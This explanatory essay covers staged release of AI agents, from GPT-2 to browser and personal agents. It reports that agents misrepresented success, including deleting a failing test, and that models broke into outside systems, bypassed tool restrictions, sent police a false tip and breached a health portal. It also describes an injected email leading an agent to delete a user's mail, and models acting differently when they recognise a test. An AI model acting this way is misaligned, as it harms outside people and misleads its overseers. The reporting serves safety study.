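In its live training, Cursor sends each new checkpoint to customers within hours. Developers of agents that can read a person's email or spend their money usually start more cautiously, with a small group of users and a short list of permitted actions, and expand both as they gain confidence. This approach, called *staged release*, resembles Waymo's practice of opening one city at a time. The agent encounters real situations, including those its own mistakes lead to, while the developer limits how many people those mistakes can affect.

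### From GPT-2 to agents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study the risks.

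OpenAI had trained all four versions of GPT-2 before it released the first, so nothing it learned during the release could improve the model. During the delay, OpenAI built a program for detecting GPT-2's text and found no strong evidence of misuse, which informed its decision to continue. The delay protected people only while nobody else could build an equivalent model, and in August two computer science graduates published their own replication of the full version.

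OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because it could not take back a model that people had downloaded. Most agents now run on the developer's computers, so the developer can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The developer can also restrict which websites the agent visits and require a person's approval for some actions. But unlike GPT-2, which only wrote text, an agent can send emails and delete files, and withdrawing it does not undo those actions.

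### The case for real use, and who bears the risk

Developers argue that laboratory tests cannot reproduce the situations an agent will meet. When Anthropic announced a browser agent in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it wrote that internal testing could not replicate the requests people make, the sites they visit or the malicious content they come across.

Records of real use contain failures that a standard benchmark would not count. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. A benchmark that only runs the finished code does not check whether the agent described its work honestly. Engineers could easily add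 such a check, so these sessions are better evidence that developers learn from real use what to test for than that a laboratory could never have found the problem.

A small preview is good at finding common faults, but a month without serious mistakes is only weak evidence that an agent has no rare ones. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 users each give it five tasks a day for a month. Over those 150,000 tasks, the developer should expect one or two serious mistakes, and there is a 22% chance of seeing none. If the developer then opens the agent to a million people who use it at the same rate, it will make about 50 such mistakes a day.

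A small preview may also attract fewer attackers, since criminals have much more reason to plant traps for an agent that millions of people use than for one that 1,000 people use. In this way, releasing the agent more widely changes its surroundings, much as a robotaxi changes how other drivers behave.

The main objection is that people outside the company bear part of the risk. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, complains that AI systems have pursued their goals by illegitimate means against real companies that had not agreed to it, and that people could switch off the safeguards meant to prevent this. The objection is weakest for a volunteer who lets an agent sort her own calendar. It is stronger for a colleague who receives a wrong email from the agent, and strongest for the owner of a website that an agent breaks into, who may not know about the trial. Limiting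 the number of users does not by itself protect outsiders, because one agent can contact thousands of them.

### A browser agent for a thousand users

In August 2025, Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, an agent that could see the web page a user was looking at, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 people from a waiting list, all subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. It asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work.

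Several limits applied to what the agent could do:

- Users could grant or withdraw its access to any website.
- Anthropic blocked some categories of site altogether, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.
- The agent had to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing something, buying something or sharing personal data.
- An experimental autonomous mode removed many of these requests but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

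Anthropic was most worried about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the agent will follow them. In one test, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email, asked for emails to be deleted and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude found the message while going through the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking her.

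Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 kinds of attack. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. The company then gave the model better instructions about sensitive data, blocked risky sites and began adding classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. The success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

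Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. The figure is the chance that a deliberate attack works, not that an ordinary task goes wrong. But if a user's agent met ten such attacks, each with an independent 11.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%.

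All these tests used autonomous mode, so they left out the protection a user provides by reading a request and refusing it. Pilot users who kept the confirmations on were probably safer than the 11.2% figure suggests. How much safer depended on how carefully they read the requests, which the tests did not measure.

These first improvements addressed errors that Anthropic's own testers had found before the pilot began. The pilot was meant to find attacks the testers had not thought of. Anthropic planned to use examples from the pilot to train the classifiers and future models, and to design better permission controls.

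### Filters first, then the model

By November 2025 Anthropic was confident enough to open the extension to all Max subscribers. It had built a stronger automated attacker, which got 100 attempts in each test environment and could combine techniques known to work. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
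|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards, mainly better classifiers and a better response when they detect an attack, cut successful attacks on every model to about a fifth. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 reduced successful attacks by less than a third under either set of safeguards. The safeguards therefore accounted for most of the improvement between the two stages. Anthropic had also trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for recognising and refusing malicious instructions in simulated web pages. That part of the training did not depend on attacks on pilot users.

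In 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available on every paid plan, ending its trial period. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, which it uses to train later models and improve the filters. Like DAgger's dataset, the library keeps its old examples. Errors in real use therefore fed both training and filters, but Anthropic does not say how much of the library came from real use. The testers and automated attackers might have produced nearly the same result on their own.

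The newer tests also show how quickly a low attack success rate can go out of date. In November, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. In a later evaluation, which used stronger attacks from professional testers, the rate for the same model and safeguards was 16.7%. Newer models with newer safeguards did much better. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in cases that Anthropic judged to be of low severity. These results are strong evidence of progress against the attacks tested, but they cannot show how the agent would do against attackers who change their methods in response.

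### From approving actions to watching them

The general release also allowed Claude in Chrome to approve its own actions if a classifier judges them safe and consistent with what the user asked for. Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can switch this off. According to Anthropic's safety guide, automatic approval is the default in one version of the browser panel. The classifier can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy of it.

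By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's argument for auto mode is that people stop reading these requests, a problem that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". It describes two older alternatives, confining the agent to a sandbox, where each new ability needs setting up, and turning off every request, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a middle tier in which a program decides whether to allow an action. The program's role is like that of the Blocker in the Atari experiments, and it too can miss a kind of mistake it was not built to recognise.

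A laboratory can hardly find out in advance how people will use these permissions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

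Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. According to Anthropic, new users have little reason to interrupt because they check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change resembles the move from DAgger's constant labels to HG-DAgger's occasional takeovers.

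This is more encouraging than research on automation complacency would suggest, but it is not conclusive. Both figures are averages over people with similar experience, so the users who interrupt may not be the same ones who approve everything automatically. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks, which would need more interruptions from any user. The study also counts only interruptions, not the mistakes that nobody noticed.

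Interruptions would make poor training data if a developer used them directly as corrections, because users interrupt for many reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or had changed their minds. Tesla's customers take over from the car for similarly mixed reasons.

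An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions usefully supplement human supervision because the user may not know which step the agent is unsure about. But Composer learned to ask questions because this avoided losing points, so a high rate of questions does not prove that an agent asks at the right moments.

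Among the actions of agents built by other companies, about 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Human involvement was 67% for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved, so the true figures for supervision are probably lower.

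The study led to recommendations, not to any reported change in training or filters. Anthropic advises developers to monitor agents after release and make them easy to interrupt. It advises governments not to require people to approve every action, which it thinks would cause delays without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though approval fatigue is a real argument for it. The evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result before using it. A patient whose agent rearranges her medical appointments may not be able to do that.

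### Personal agents and higher-paying customers

OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, in stages by subscription price. It launched them for its higher tiers in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they can start these tasks without a new request.

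Charging a high price is a convenient way to limit the number of users, and people on expensive plans may be more experienced with AI, but paying more does not make someone a better supervisor. Anthropic's pilot also took its users from an expensive plan, but it used a waiting list and asked people with sensitive work not to take part.

An agent that acts without being asked is also harder to stop in time. Suppose it misreads a message about a postponed conference as a cancellation. It might cancel the user's hotel, email the organisers to withdraw her talk and buy a ticket home for the wrong week before she next looks at her phone. Each action follows sensibly from the one before, so a filter that checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong. Asking her to confirm the hotel cancellation would have stopped the sequence at the start.

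By opening Dots to cheaper plans, OpenAI showed that it was willing to accept the risk with more users. Outsiders can't tell from this whether mistakes made during the first subscribers' use changed the model or its filters, or only informed the decision to expand access. They would need a record of the errors and of what OpenAI did about each.

### Mistakes in testing that reached the public

Staged release is meant to control what happens once people outside the company start using an agent. In 2026, however, several serious mistakes during testing affected people who were not users.

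Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skills on exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left the model connected to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the safeguards that released models have.

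Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish the task. The false instructions were the testers' mistake, but a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence contradicted them. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

A search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August its staff found records that the search had missed, including a fourth case from January. They then searched 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million most likely to involve internet access, and found no others as severe. Nobody was in a position to stop the model in January, because the case went unnoticed for about seven months.

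These errors led to a new classifier, which Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August. The classifier watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Unlike a search of old records, it blocks the action before it runs. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its policy, rather than correcting the model, and no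 longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

A third group of incidents came from less obviously dangerous work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged that the effects were minimal.

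In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on public sale since the previous October, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The police marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported in October that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it was not believable, but a more convincing one could have sent officers after an innocent person.

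Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company will keep it off until it is confident that it can control its agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. The same article reports that Anthropic considered its training in good behaviour not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. Anthropic thus admitted that the model needs more training, but its immediate remedy was again a policy.

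Withholding live access prevents a model from sending a false tip to the police, but it also prevents developers from seeing whether the model would still try to send one on a real site. They can instead test it in a sandbox, on copies of websites with realistic forms. This is probably adequate for catching the errors Anthropic has already found, but less so for unforeseen ones.

In a more consequential case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Neither the portal's managers nor Medicare's patients had agreed to take part in a trial. The consequence on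 the public record is that Australia plans tougher regulation, which does not show whether OpenAI also trained the fault out of later models.

### When the model recognises a test

Testing before release is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A policy's actions depend on what it observes, and a test often looks different from real work. For example, the names may be obviously invented, or the files may contain only what the task needs. If the model behaves differently because of these signs, its errors may not appear until it has real users. Comma.ai's driving policy had a simpler version of this problem when it used distortions in simulated images as clues to the right steering angle.

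The effect on a safety estimate can be large. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is then

(1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%

This is a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

Anthropic has measured how often recognizing a test affects Claude's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

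A model that recognises a test might mention it, or choose more carefully between two harmless options, so the figure does not mean that 43% of the good behaviour was for show. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

It is not obvious whether agents behave better in safety tests or in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The situations were long tasks in which the agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests.

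The gap apparently depended on what the model guessed the test was for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose moved its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved it in the other. For example, an agent that thinks it is being tested on persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

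These results weaken the claim that tests always hide errors, but they do not make tests easier to trust. If recognizing a test could only make a model look safer, a developer could require a wider safety margin. When it can also make the model look less safe, the developer needs to compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do regularly. This comparison is only possible once the model is in use, so it can guide the later stages of a release but not the decision to begin one, except by analogy with older models.

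The opposite confusion is also dangerous. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models acted on real systems while treating them as a simulation. A model that behaved the same way whether or not it thought a situation was real would have avoided both problems. Anthropic asks for this behavior in the written principles it trains Claude on.

### Waiting before internal use

A developer's own staff are usually an agent's first users, and some of them use it to build the next model. An error at this stage could be hard to contain. For example, if the agent writes a program for preparing training data that has a subtle bug, the next model might learn from the faulty data before anyone notices, and then help to build the model after that.

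In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced an experiment with delaying one internal use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, along with outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. Staff may still use the model for other work during the delay.

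Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, which *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, puts at 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 14 days is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the views of a group of forecasters who consider Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. They believe that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

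The incidents of 2026 support the view that two weeks is short. The false police tip went undetected for about two months and the January break-in for about seven. METR's investigation of the break-ins was initially planned for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. Anthropic's newer monitoring may find such errors much faster, and testers who concentrate on one model can do a lot in two weeks. But if they find something worrying on the thirteenth day, the wait won't help unless they can extend it.

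The 14-day rule also differs from a limited preview because it produces no data by itself. People can correct errors during the wait only if they use the time to run the model and study what it does, in sandboxes or in supervised work where a mistake can be undone. If the model recognises those sandboxes as tests, people may miss some of the errors it would make in real research, even with a much longer wait.
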